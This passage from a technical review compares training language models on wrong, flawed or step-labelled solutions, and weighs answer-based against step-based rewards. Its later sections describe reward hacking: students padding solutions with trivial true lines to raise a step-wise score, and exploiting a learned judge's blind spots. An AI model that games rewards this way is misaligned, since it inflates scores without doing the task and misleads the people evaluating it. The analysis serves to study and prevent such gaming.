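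The full set was more than twice as large as the filtered one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of correctness from the effect of quantity. Filtering also removed many long solutions to hard problems, and the standard deviation in length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A random 421 of the 1,000 solutions would have made a better comparison.

Each contest also has only 30 problems, so the differences are two problems and six problems. What seems to be the same method and model scored 53.3% on HMMT25 in this comparison but 32.7% in the main results, which average 16 attempts per problem. The six-problem lead could therefore be mostly luck. On AIME25, the model scored well below its original 73.3% after training on either set. Fan and colleagues didn't measure step-wise error rates either.

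### Ordinary mistakes and wholly flawed solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared wrong solutions of different severity. Their teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote up to 64 solutions to each training problem in MATH, and they kept one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed. They also prompted the teacher to write completely flawed solutions. When they inspected these, they found invented formulas and false lemmas, and every answer was wrong. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on different sets and tested it on 500 MATH problems:

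| Training solutions | Share with wrong answers | Score | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0% | 17% | 0.86 |
| Teacher's right answers | 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| Right answers, with 25% flawed solutions | 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| Right answers, with 50% flawed solutions | 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| Right answers, with 75% flawed solutions | 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| Flawed solutions only | 100% | 8% | 0.59 |
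| Teacher's ordinary wrong answers | 100% | 19% | 0.58 |

The student scored 19% after training on ordinary wrong answers and 8% after training on flawed solutions. The same teacher wrote both sets, and every solution had a wrong answer, so the outcome error rate can't explain the difference. With 500 test problems, a gap of 11 points is too large to be due to chance. Before training, the student scored 12% with no examples in the prompt, so the ordinary wrong answers seem to have helped it, while the flawed solutions made it worse.

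This comparison comes close to the single-teacher experiment that He and colleagues proposed, and the result favours severity as the explanation. But Chandra and colleagues didn't count wrong steps, so the result doesn't show how much harm each extra error does. The special prompt may also have changed the length or tone of the flawed solutions. The similar starting losses mean only that the two sets were about equally predictable for the student model.

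Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's solutions with right answers and ten with wrong answers, all to the same problems. Six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor faults, and four of the right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. Ten solutions of each kind are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that answer matching did a poor job of separating good reasoning from bad.

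Right answers mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The scores were:

| Student | After right answers | After wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34% | 18% |

Chandra and colleagues attribute the gap to the exact sequence of operations that the puzzle requires. The step-wise error rate may also be a poor measure for this puzzle. Suppose the solver must make 22 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7. The solution is 3 × 5 + 7. A solver who tries 3 + 5 × 7 and gets 38 has made no arithmetic mistake. If the solver then claims to have reached the target, that claim may be the only native error in a long attempt, so the error rate would be low even though the attempt gives the student no example of a successful search.

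### Style and familiarity

The human-written solutions in MATH are a problem for any measure that counts only errors. Chandra and colleagues treat them as fully correct, yet Gemma-2-2B scored 2 points lower on MATH after training on them than after training on the teacher's wrong answers. That difference could be chance, but the gaps were much larger on GSM8K, where each training set had 594 solutions. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after the teacher's right answers and 40% after its wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 39%, 58% and 59%.

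Chandra and colleagues explain this partly by how closely the text resembles what the student would write itself. The student's initial loss was 0.86 on the human solutions to the MATH problems and about 0.57 on the teacher's. Since unlikely tokens produce the largest updates in fine-tuning, a student trained on unfamiliar text may spend part of its training learning wording and layout.

As a test, Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrased the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. Gemma-2-2B scored 20% on MATH with the paraphrases and 17% with the originals. The larger Gemma-2-9B scored 37% with the paraphrases and 30% with the originals, compared with 34% with the teacher's right answers and 32% with its wrong ones. If the paraphrases kept the mathematics unchanged, wording alone can matter more than whether the answers are right.

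However, paraphrasing made the text only slightly more familiar. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. Even a small gain in familiarity may help a lot, or the paraphrases may have differed in another way, such as the paraphrasing model spelling out some compressed reasoning despite its instructions. A person could check this by labelling missing steps in a sample of the original and paraphrased solutions.

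Results from Yu and colleagues also suggest that it matters which model writes the answers. When Gemma3-12B-it replaced Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the two Qwen3 students scored about 4 points lower after training on right answers. Replacing right answers with wrong ones from the same teacher changed their scores by less than one point. Qwen's style may have been closer to the students' own, although the two teachers also differ in skill.

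In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored higher after training on its own solutions than on those from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, by 6.7 points on AIME25 and 26.6 on HMMT25. But training on another set of solutions it hadn't written gave scores within 4 points of those from its own solutions on both contests. Each contest has 30 problems, so these results can't establish that a model learns best from its own style.

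Familiarity is unlikely to explain all of He and colleagues' results. Their student was Llama-3-8B, so solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model in the same family, should have been among the more familiar. Yet the student scored about 9 points higher on MATH when trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions than on Llama-3-70B-Instruct's. Anyone with the original data could test this further, without training a model, by calculating the student's starting loss on each teacher's solutions.

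### Errors that stay in one line and errors that spread

He and colleagues excused inherited errors, but an older experiment suggests that these can do considerable harm. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) trained Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 calculations for each task. A program wrote out each calculation step by step, for instance adding two numbers digit by digit and recording each carry. The method and wording therefore stayed the same while the researchers introduced errors in two ways.

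They added what they call static noise by changing digits at random after the program had finished, so each change affected only the place where it occurred. They added dynamic noise by changing a value while the program was running, and later steps then used the changed value. Solution A to the rectangle problem resembles dynamic noise because its later lines use the wrong width. With static noise, line 4 would still give the width as 4 cm, but the next lines would use the true width of 5 cm and reach 65 cm².

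The student tolerated a surprising amount of static noise. It learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when every training solution contained errors and 70% of the digits were wrong, and it failed only when 90% were wrong. It tolerated less noise on harder tasks, such as finding the median of a list, but training with 25% of the digits wrong still did little harm.

Dynamic noise was more damaging. When the program altered new values more than half the time, the student failed at every task. For medians, it struggled once the rate passed 30%, and could no longer reliably learn how or when to divide by two.

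Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a student can look back at several earlier lines, so one wrong line does little harm if the others are right. An error that spreads makes the later lines unreliable too.

Random errors may also cancel out across the training set. If each altered digit becomes one of the other nine at random, then altering 70% of the digits leaves the right digit in 30% of cases and puts each wrong digit in about 8%, so the right digit is still by far the most common. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common and the data no longer indicates which is right, which fits the point where the student failed. Errors wouldn't cancel if a teacher misread "more than" in the same way every time. Students may therefore tolerate many random errors but still learn a mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

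The native error rate would probably rank these training sets in the wrong order. With 70% of digits altered, nearly every line has a native error. A set with moderate dynamic noise has fewer native errors and many inherited ones, which the rate doesn't count, but the student learned less from it. This is a good reason to report inherited errors separately instead of leaving them out.

This doesn't prove that an inherited error is as harmful as a native one. The dynamic noise also made some solutions much longer, which Havrilla and Iyer say affected performance. The two noise levels aren't equivalent, since one is the chance of altering a digit and the other is the chance of altering a whole value. Havrilla and Iyer didn't convert either level into a share of wrong steps, and they scored students only on their answers.

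Deleting three-quarters of the lines from every solution cut accuracy on addition to 60%, but deleting all the intermediate lines resulted in 91% accuracy. Irregular gaps seem to have hurt the student's accuracy more than consistently omitting the working. A teacher that skips different steps each time could therefore produce a worse student than one that always skips the same steps, even if neither makes a false statement.

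### When a student can answer without the steps

Poor solutions can also appear harmless because the test problems are too easy. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a set of artificial word problems whose solution steps a program can check. For some of the models, they replaced each problem's worked solution with one from an unrelated problem. These models wrote irrelevant solutions to the test problems, and none of their solutions passed the check. They still answered 82% of the test problems correctly when those problems were at most as long as the ones in training.

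This might suggest that the content of the steps is unimportant, but the results by problem length show otherwise:

| Working shown in training | 1 to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
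| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Students trained without any working scored 88% on problems of familiar length, so the unrelated solutions probably lowered scores slightly. Most of those problems were short enough for the models to solve without writing anything useful. On problems with 15 operations, valid steps raised the score from 25% to 99%. The scores of 16% to 18% on longer problems mean very little, because always answering 0 would score about 15%.

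Chandra and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Right answers had no advantage over wrong ones on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, a 4-point advantage on MATH for Gemma-2-2B, and a much larger one on Countdown. In Yu and colleagues' results, however, neither group led consistently, even on the 2024 AIME, the hardest of their five tests. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine whether wrong answers do harm.

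The scrambled solutions also show why it helps to measure how much of a solution is sound. No solution passed the check after training on scrambled or unrelated working. But the student trained with only the first 10% of sentences scrambled scored 98.5% on problems with 15 operations, compared with 19.9% for the student trained on unrelated working. A step-wise measure could distinguish these two kinds of training data, which a pass-or-fail check of the whole solution does not. Puduppully and colleagues report the share of solutions in which every step was valid, not the average share of wrong steps.

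An experiment on supervision quality should check the students' steps as well as their answers, because even students trained on valid working can reach right answers through invalid solutions. The share of their right answers with invalid solutions rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. None of these solutions failed because of an arithmetic error. About half of those at 23 operations were internally consistent and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

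### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would extend the single-teacher experiment that He and colleagues proposed, by varying the kind of error and how far it spreads as well as the number of errors. Except in a reworded set, the length and wording would stay almost the same. For solutions of 12 steps, the training sets could be:

| Training set | Change to each solution | Native error rate | Final answer | Purpose |
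|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0% | Right | Baseline |
| Early slip | One arithmetic slip in step 3, carried forward | 8.3% | Wrong | Effect of one native error and its consequences |
| Last-step slip | One arithmetic slip in step 12 | 8.3% | Wrong | Effect of one native error alone |
| Isolated slip | One slip in step 3, with later steps using the true value | 8.3% | Right | Effect of an error that doesn't spread |
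| Four slips | Four arithmetic slips, carried forward | 33.3% | Wrong | Effect of the number of errors |
| False rule | One invented rule in step 3, carried forward | 8.3% | Wrong | Effect of the kind of error |
| Reworded | None, but another model paraphrases the text | 0% | Right | Effect of style |

If native errors cause the harm, four slips should produce a worse student than one. If inherited errors matter too, an early slip should do more harm than a slip in the last step. If style matters most, the largest difference should be between the clean and reworded sets. If only the final answer matters, all the sets with wrong answers should produce similar students.

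The isolated slip needs careful labelling. A later step that uses the true value contradicts the line containing the slip, so a strict judge could count that step as a second native error. The true error rate would then be higher than in the table.

Each type of error should also come in a varied and a repeated version. In the false-rule set, for instance, one version would use a different invented rule in each solution, and the other would use the same rule in all of them. This would show whether varied errors cancel out while a repeated one teaches the student a misconception.

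In He and colleagues' experiments, students lost about 0.6 points on MATH for each point of step-wise error. At that rate, one slip would lower a student's score by roughly 5 points and four slips by roughly 20. With 500 test problems, the margin of error for the difference between two students is about 6 points, too wide to detect the effect of one slip reliably. With 5,000 problems, it is about 2 points. Each set would also need several training runs. At an hour per run, as in He and colleagues' experiments, five runs on each of the seven sets would take about 35 hours.

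The test problems should include some that are longer than those in training, because a student trained on the false rule might avoid the rule on easy problems and use it when stuck. A program or a well-tested judge should check each student's steps and record whether the student repeats the kind of error in its training data.

Parts of this experiment already exist. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes 361 versions of a fine-tuned model. They cover six kinds of error, two places to insert the error, and ten levels of corruption from 10% to 100%. Each combination has three versions: wrong reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with the right answer swapped in, and right reasoning with a wrong answer swapped in. The remaining version is trained only on correct solutions.

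This design can separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the steps, which answer matching can't do. It can also test the case for excusing inherited errors, because each solution's one native error is in either the first equation or the last, and an error in the first leaves many more lines to inherit it. If both placements produced equally good students, that would support excusing inherited errors. The design can't test everything in the table, because it doesn't vary the number of native errors within a solution or include errors whose consequences stop after one line.

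Puduppully and colleagues summarise two related experiments outside mathematics. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) trained models to answer questions from either correct or incorrect reasoning, always followed by the right answer, and found that incorrect reasoning didn't necessarily lower accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) found that unrelated reasoning gave much of the benefit of valid reasoning in maze problems. Both results make a no-working control, which Puduppully and colleagues included, more important because a student may reach its answers without using the steps.

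Researchers also have ways to produce the altered solutions. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used a program to make 900 faulty solutions from 500 simple word problems. The program inserted one of five kinds of error at a chosen step and recalculated everything after it. The paper studied how models detect errors, but the method would also suit training data. False rules are harder to insert this way because they can change the plan of the whole solution. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) instead has a model write a new solution containing a chosen class of error. These solutions may look more natural, but their length and style are harder to control.

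*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) inserted single errors at the start of solutions for reinforcement learning. This is a different test because the student continues from the error instead of copying it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used fine-tuning, with one to four errors in 20% of the solutions, but it left the wrong steps out of the loss, so the students read them without learning to write them. In the experiment above, training one student with the wrong steps in the loss and another with them left out of the loss would show whether the harm comes from copying an error or from reading it.

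## Using step verdicts to filter data and to reward a model

Developers have to decide what to do with flawed solutions even before such experiments show which errors do the most harm. In supervised fine-tuning, they can use step labels to choose or correct solutions before training the student on them. In reinforcement learning, they can use the labels as part of the reward for the student's own attempts.

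### Four rules for the same ten solutions

The simplest rule is to keep solutions with right answers and discard the rest. A developer with step labels can instead keep every solution whose step-wise error rate is below a threshold, cut each solution just before its first native error, or repair the wrong steps. Suppose a teacher writes these ten solutions:

| Solution | Answer | Steps | Native errors | Inherited errors | First native error | Native error rate |
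|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 8 | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 10 | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 12 | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| 4 | Right | 6 | 2 | 2 | Step 1 | 33% |
| 5 | Right | 5 | 2 | 1 | Step 3 | 40% |
| 6 | Wrong | 10 | 1 | 1 | Step 9 | 10% |
| 7 | Wrong | 12 | 1 | 0 | Step 12 | 8% |
| 8 | Wrong | 20 | 1 | 14 | Step 3 | 5% |
| 9 | Wrong | 6 | 5 | 1 | Step 1 | 83% |
| 10 | Wrong | 8 | 3 | 4 | Step 2 | 38% |

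Answer matching keeps solutions 1 to 5. A threshold of 10% keeps 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, so the two rules agree on only three of the solutions they keep. Each rule gives the student different material:

| Rule | Solutions used | Steps | Native errors | Inherited errors | Unfinished solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1–5 | 41 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Error rate of 10% or less | 1–3, 6–8 | 72 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
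| Cut before the first native error | 1–3, parts of 5–8 and 10 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep 1–3, repair 6–8 | 1–3, 6–8 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold gives the student more steps than answer matching does, and a smaller share of them contain native errors (4% instead of 10%). But counting inherited errors too, 25% of the steps it keeps are wrong, compared with 17% for answer matching. Most of the difference comes from solution 8, where an early error carries into 14 later steps. Errors that carried into later steps did the most damage in Havrilla and Iyer's experiments, so a threshold on native errors alone could keep solutions it should remove. A second threshold on inherited errors would remove solution 8 and keep 6 and 7.

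Cutting keeps only sound steps, because steps before the first error can't inherit one. It keeps 11 good steps from solution 7, which answer matching discards entirely. However, five of the eight remaining texts stop before reaching an answer, and a student trained on them may learn to stop early too. The developer can reduce this risk by omitting the end-of-text marker. Cutting also gives the student fewer endings than beginnings to train on.

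Repair keeps the solutions complete, but it takes more work than correcting the native errors alone. Repairing solutions 6 to 8 means correcting three steps and recalculating the 15 that inherited their mistakes. Answer matching is a useful check on the result, but a judge should also read the new steps, because the model making the repair could solve the problem separately and paste in the answer.

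Similar methods already exist. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, describe an earlier method, LEMA, that fine-tunes models on wrong solutions paired with corrected ones. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) applies cutting and rewriting while a model answers questions, not during training. A scoring model finds the weakest step, and the answering model keeps the text up to that point and rewrites the rest. A developer could use the same procedure to produce training data.

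No experiment seems to have compared all four rules on the same solutions. For a set like this one, it would be sensible to keep solutions 1 to 3, repair 6 to 8, and discard 4, 5, 9 and 10, whose reasoning would need replacing almost entirely. Discarding every solution with a wrong answer could waste useful material, because students in Yu and colleagues' experiments learned a lot from a single teacher's wrong solutions.

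These rules also depend on the judge's accuracy. Suppose every solution in a set has ten steps, and half of the solutions are flawless while the other half contain one native error each. The judge catches 60% of native errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its verdicts are independent. If the developer keeps only solutions with no flags, 60% of the flawless solutions survive (0.95¹⁰), along with 25% of the flawed ones (0.4 × 0.95⁹). The filter therefore discards 40% of the flawless solutions, and about 30% of what it keeps is still flawed. With 40 steps, only 13% of flawless solutions would survive, so a strict filter can remove most of the long solutions to hard problems. Setting the threshold as a rate of flags per step, or having the judge check flagged steps again, would discard fewer good solutions.

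### How a reward reaches the steps

Reinforcement learning requires credit assignment, which means deciding how much to encourage or discourage each part of an attempt. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the student attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Every token in a right attempt then gets a credit of 0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, before a rescaling that doesn't affect the comparison.

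A reward based on steps can give different credit to different lines. The table applies three rewards to solution A to the rectangle problem, with its first two lines combined so that it has five steps. The step rewards are +1 for an acceptable step and −1 for an unacceptable one:

| Step | Label | Answer reward | Punish native errors only | Punish everything from the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
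| 1. 2(w + 2w + 3) = 36 | Correct | −0.25 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. 3w + 3 = 18 | Correct | −0.25 | +1 | +1 |
| 3. 3w = 12, so w = 4 | Native error | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| 4. Length = 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 | Inherited error | −0.25 | +1 | −1 |
| 5. Area = 4 × 11 = 44 | Inherited error | −0.25 | +1 | −1 |

The answer reward discourages the correct equation in step 1 as strongly as the bad subtraction in step 3. Other attempts that contain step 1 reduce the harm. If all eight attempts begin with it, its credits are two of 0.75 and six of −0.25, which add up to zero. The false claim that w = 4 appears only in failed attempts, so its credits are all negative and don't cancel. An answer reward can therefore distinguish the bad step from the correct one, but only over many attempts, and a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal.

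Steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from a wrong value. The answer reward discourages them because they too appear only in failed solutions. Penalizing only native errors encourages them, which teaches the student to calculate correctly from whatever values it has but gives it no incentive to go back and check a suspicious one. Penalizing every step from the first error onward gives it an incentive to stop or backtrack, but also penalizes 4 × 11 = 44, even though the multiplication is correct.

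Many algorithms credit a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, which can give a step the wrong credit. If the reward penalizes only native errors, step 3 gets −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, even though its subtraction is wrong. If the reward penalizes everything from the first error, steps 1 and 2 get −1 and −2, although both are correct. Comparing each sum with the student's usual total from the same point corrects much of this distortion. A developer who wants each step's credit to reflect that step's own correctness should check both how the judge labels steps and how the algorithm adds up rewards.

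Amjith and colleagues tested an answer reward on problems where the student has to continue from a wrong value. GPT-4o-mini wrote a first step containing one error, and Qwen3-4B had to finish the solution. A correct final answer received a reward of 1 and anything else received −1, so the model was penalized for reasoning correctly from the error and rewarded for repairing it. After training on a mix of flawed and clean openings, the model solved 24 of 100 problems with flawed openings, compared with 19 after training on clean problems alone. Both versions solved 41 of 100 normal problems.

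This is weak evidence that an answer reward can teach a student to repair mistakes. The 5-point difference between 24% and 19% has a standard error of about 6 points. The untrained model solved 20 problems, so the claim that ordinary training made the student more gullible rests on a difference of one problem.

### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K's grade-school problems. In their main comparison, they trained one copy of the model on human-written solutions. Another copy, first prompted with five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem. They trained it on the solutions with right answers and repeated the process for several rounds. They called this second method reinforcement learning, but each round was supervised fine-tuning on filtered data, so the comparison also tests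 keeping only solutions with right answers.

The final-answer error rates were similar, 22.3% for the model trained on human solutions and 23.5% for the model trained on filtered ones. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of those from the first model contained a reasoning error, compared with 19.8% from the second. Annotators often disagreed about these errors, but the first model did better whether errors were counted only when both annotators found them (4.8% versus 7.9%) or when at least one did (18.0% versus 31.7%).

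The two models differed in who wrote their training solutions as well as in the type of supervision. A further set of runs is more useful for judging filters, because it varied how the team chose among the model's own solutions. At test time, all of these models wrote 96 solutions and used a reward model to pick one:

| Starting point | Which solutions the model trained on | Final-answer error | Reasoning error, right answers only |
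|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Those with right answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Best score from a reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | A random one with a right answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Best score from a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Best next step, from a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

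When the model had never seen human solutions, choosing solutions by a learned score reduced reasoning errors far more than choosing them by correct answers. But the last two rows are nearly identical, so human step labels brought no visible benefit over answer labels. The comparison was uneven, since the step labels covered only 1,560 solutions, while the reward model that used answer labels trained on 96 solutions per problem.

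Uesato and colleagues also found that the reward model trained only on answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels themselves 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the final answer. They warn that the agreement with step labels may not hold in other subjects, where wrong reasoning more often leads to highly rated results.

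In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels had a clear advantage on the harder problems in MATH. They used a stronger model and many more human labels, and measured how well a reward model could pick a right answer from many solutions. They also tested 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each. The reward model trained on step labels picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

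These two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Their large step-trained model replaced human labellers. Small reward models trained on its step labels did best at every data size. Those trained on its verdict on each whole solution came next, ahead of those trained on answer matching. The step labels stopped at the first error, so they added only the error's location to the whole-solution verdict. The gap between those two methods therefore shows the value of knowing where a solution goes wrong. The gap between whole-solution verdicts and answer matching shows the harm in treating lucky right answers as sound.

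Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result supports using step labels to choose among finished solutions, and by extension to filter a supervision set. It doesn't show that a student improves when a step judge supplies its reward, because a student in training can change its writing to suit the judge. The same limit applies to Pala and colleagues, who used step scores to guide a model's choice of next step. The model averaged 48.3 on six mathematics tests with their scores, compared with 46.8 with those of the strongest rival process reward model.

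### Step rewards in training and how students exploit them

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* does train students with step rewards. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. The answer reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of the student's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The results were:

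| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid solutions, 45 problems | Steps matching the reference, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

The 10-point lead in right answers is too large to come from the choice of test problems. But the paper reports one training run per reward, so we can't tell how much of the lead would remain if the runs were repeated. A reward mixing 10% steps and 90% answers scored 49.3%, below either reward alone. The paper attributes this to conflicting signals, though it could also be an unlucky run.

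The paper's table contradicts the abstract's claim that the step reward improves reasoning. After training on steps alone, only 10 of the 45 sampled solutions were valid, compared with 18 after training on answers. The solutions from step training also differed more in length from the reference solution, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in them. This small sample suggests that a reward for matching steps can produce more correct answers while making the reasoning worse.

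The reward may be partly responsible, because it doesn't test whether a step follows from its premises. A valid step that starts from a wrong value or uses an unusual method usually earns nothing, because it doesn't match any step in the reference. A student that writes the right calculation among contradictory remarks can still earn part of the reward. The final calculation in the reference normally gives the answer, so even the "steps only" reward partly checks answers. A fairer test of native errors would check whether each step follows from its premises.

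A student can also pad its solution to exploit a reward based on the step-wise error rate. The five-step solution above has one native error, so 80% of its steps earn reward. If the student adds five trivial true lines, such as "the width is a length", that share rises to 90%, although the subtraction is still wrong and the answer is still 44. A length penalty limits this, but the student can then gain by merging risky steps into one line. Basing the reward on the number of native errors instead of their share removes the incentive to pad, but it rewards a student for writing very little.

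Learned judges have weaknesses that are harder to predict. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that students trained directly on the scores of a process reward model can exploit regular mistakes in its judgements. A judge that misses 40% of errors is already a poor filter. When its scores are used as a reward, reinforcement learning can favour the kinds of error it misses, so the miss rate can rise during training. A developer should therefore have people label new samples throughout training, because a judge's initial accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on text optimized for its scores.

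Step rewards also take more work than answer rewards, because a model that judges steps has to read every attempt, and a single training run may produce hundreds of thousands of them. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing persuasive wrong solutions for labelling made each human label about 2.6 times as useful, which reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it. Extra detail in the reward doesn't always help, either. In an early trial by Amjith and colleagues, using a language model to give partial credit for preliminary steps led to 31% accuracy, compared with 34% for a plain answer reward. They dropped the judge after one run of each, which is too little to show that partial credit caused the lower accuracy.

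### Finding the bad step from answers alone

Training the step judge without step labels is cheaper. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to turn an answer label into step scores. The first spreads the credit evenly over the steps. The second scores each step by how often new completions from that point reach the correct answer. The third, the paper's own method, assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is, so a wrong answer means that at least one step is wrong.

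The judge gives each opening portion of a solution a probability p_t of containing an error. A weighted average turns these into a verdict on the whole solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares p̂ with the answer label. A smaller α makes p̂ depend more on the most suspicious portions. Suppose the judge gives the five-step solution 0.1 after steps 1 and 2 and 0.9 after steps 3, 4 and 5. With α = 1, the first two portions together carry about 23% of the weight and p̂ is 0.72. With α = 0.2, they carry about 1% and p̂ is 0.89. A small α therefore stops a wrong answer from counting against sound opening steps, but if α is too small, nearly all the training signal goes to a single portion.

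On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first error in a solution, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 40.2, while the best competing method with the same backbone scored 38.1. Both scores are far below those of the best judges trained on step labels. In another experiment, Jia, Fang and colleagues reduced human step labels to a single verdict on each whole solution and trained a judge on those verdicts. It did almost as well as a judge trained on the individual labels. The difficulty may therefore lie more in wrong verdicts, such as marking a solution correct when its errors cancel out to give the right answer, than in finding the bad step once a verdict on the reasoning is available.

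This judge scores openings, so it counts everything after the first error as wrong and can't distinguish native from inherited errors. Jia, Fang and colleagues didn't use it to train a student. They describe such training as prone to reward hacking, in which the student raises its score without doing the task better.

### Rewarding whole proofs

A developer cannot reward a model's proofs by matching final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored the first training examples. The verifier's score then became the reward for a second model that wrote proofs.

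If the verifier were rewarded only for giving the right score, it could list nonexistent faults in a bad proof and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this model's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the same model, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the scores less accurate.

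The writer had to assess its own proof too. Leaving aside a requirement about layout, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

where R_Y and s are both the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0.5 and the writer accurately says so, it earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims a perfect proof and gets an m of 0, it earns only 0.38. Admitting an error therefore pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays best.

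According to expert graders, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Those results also relied on heavy computation at test time, with up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 checks of each proof. Shao and colleagues compare the model with those of other developers, but not with a copy trained on a different reward. The results therefore show that a model can learn from verdicts on its reasoning, but they don't measure how much better this works than an answer reward.

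The verifier reads the steps but gives each proof a single score, so this is not a step reward. GRPO spreads the resulting credit over the whole text. A proof with one small gap and a proof with four can both score 0.5. The approach replaces a poor test of the whole solution with a better one, which may matter more than dividing the reward among the steps.

### When answers are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their method starts with solutions for which only the total reward is known. It estimates a reward for each step so that each solution's step rewards add up as closely as possible to its total, then passes these estimates to an algorithm that requires step rewards.

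The theorem bounds the error in the estimated value of any student π:

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

J(π) is the student's true average reward, and J with the subscript is the average under the estimated step rewards. H is the number of steps, |D| the number of solutions, and |ℛ| the number of reward functions under consideration. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant. C measures coverage, which is the largest ratio between how often the student takes a step in a given situation and how often the model that wrote the data did. If the student takes some step 10% of the time and the data contains it 1% of the time, C is at least 10.

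The theorem assumes that:

- one fixed model wrote all the solutions, independently of one another
- the known total is the sum of the true step rewards
- the true reward function is among those under consideration
- C is finite, and small enough for the bound to be useful

Even a reward based only on the final answer satisfies the second assumption, if the last step earns 1 for a right answer and every other step earns 0. With that reward, the theorem concerns how much data a student needs to get right answers, which doesn't require sound reasoning. For example, Solution C to the rectangle problem earns the full reward because its two errors cancel.

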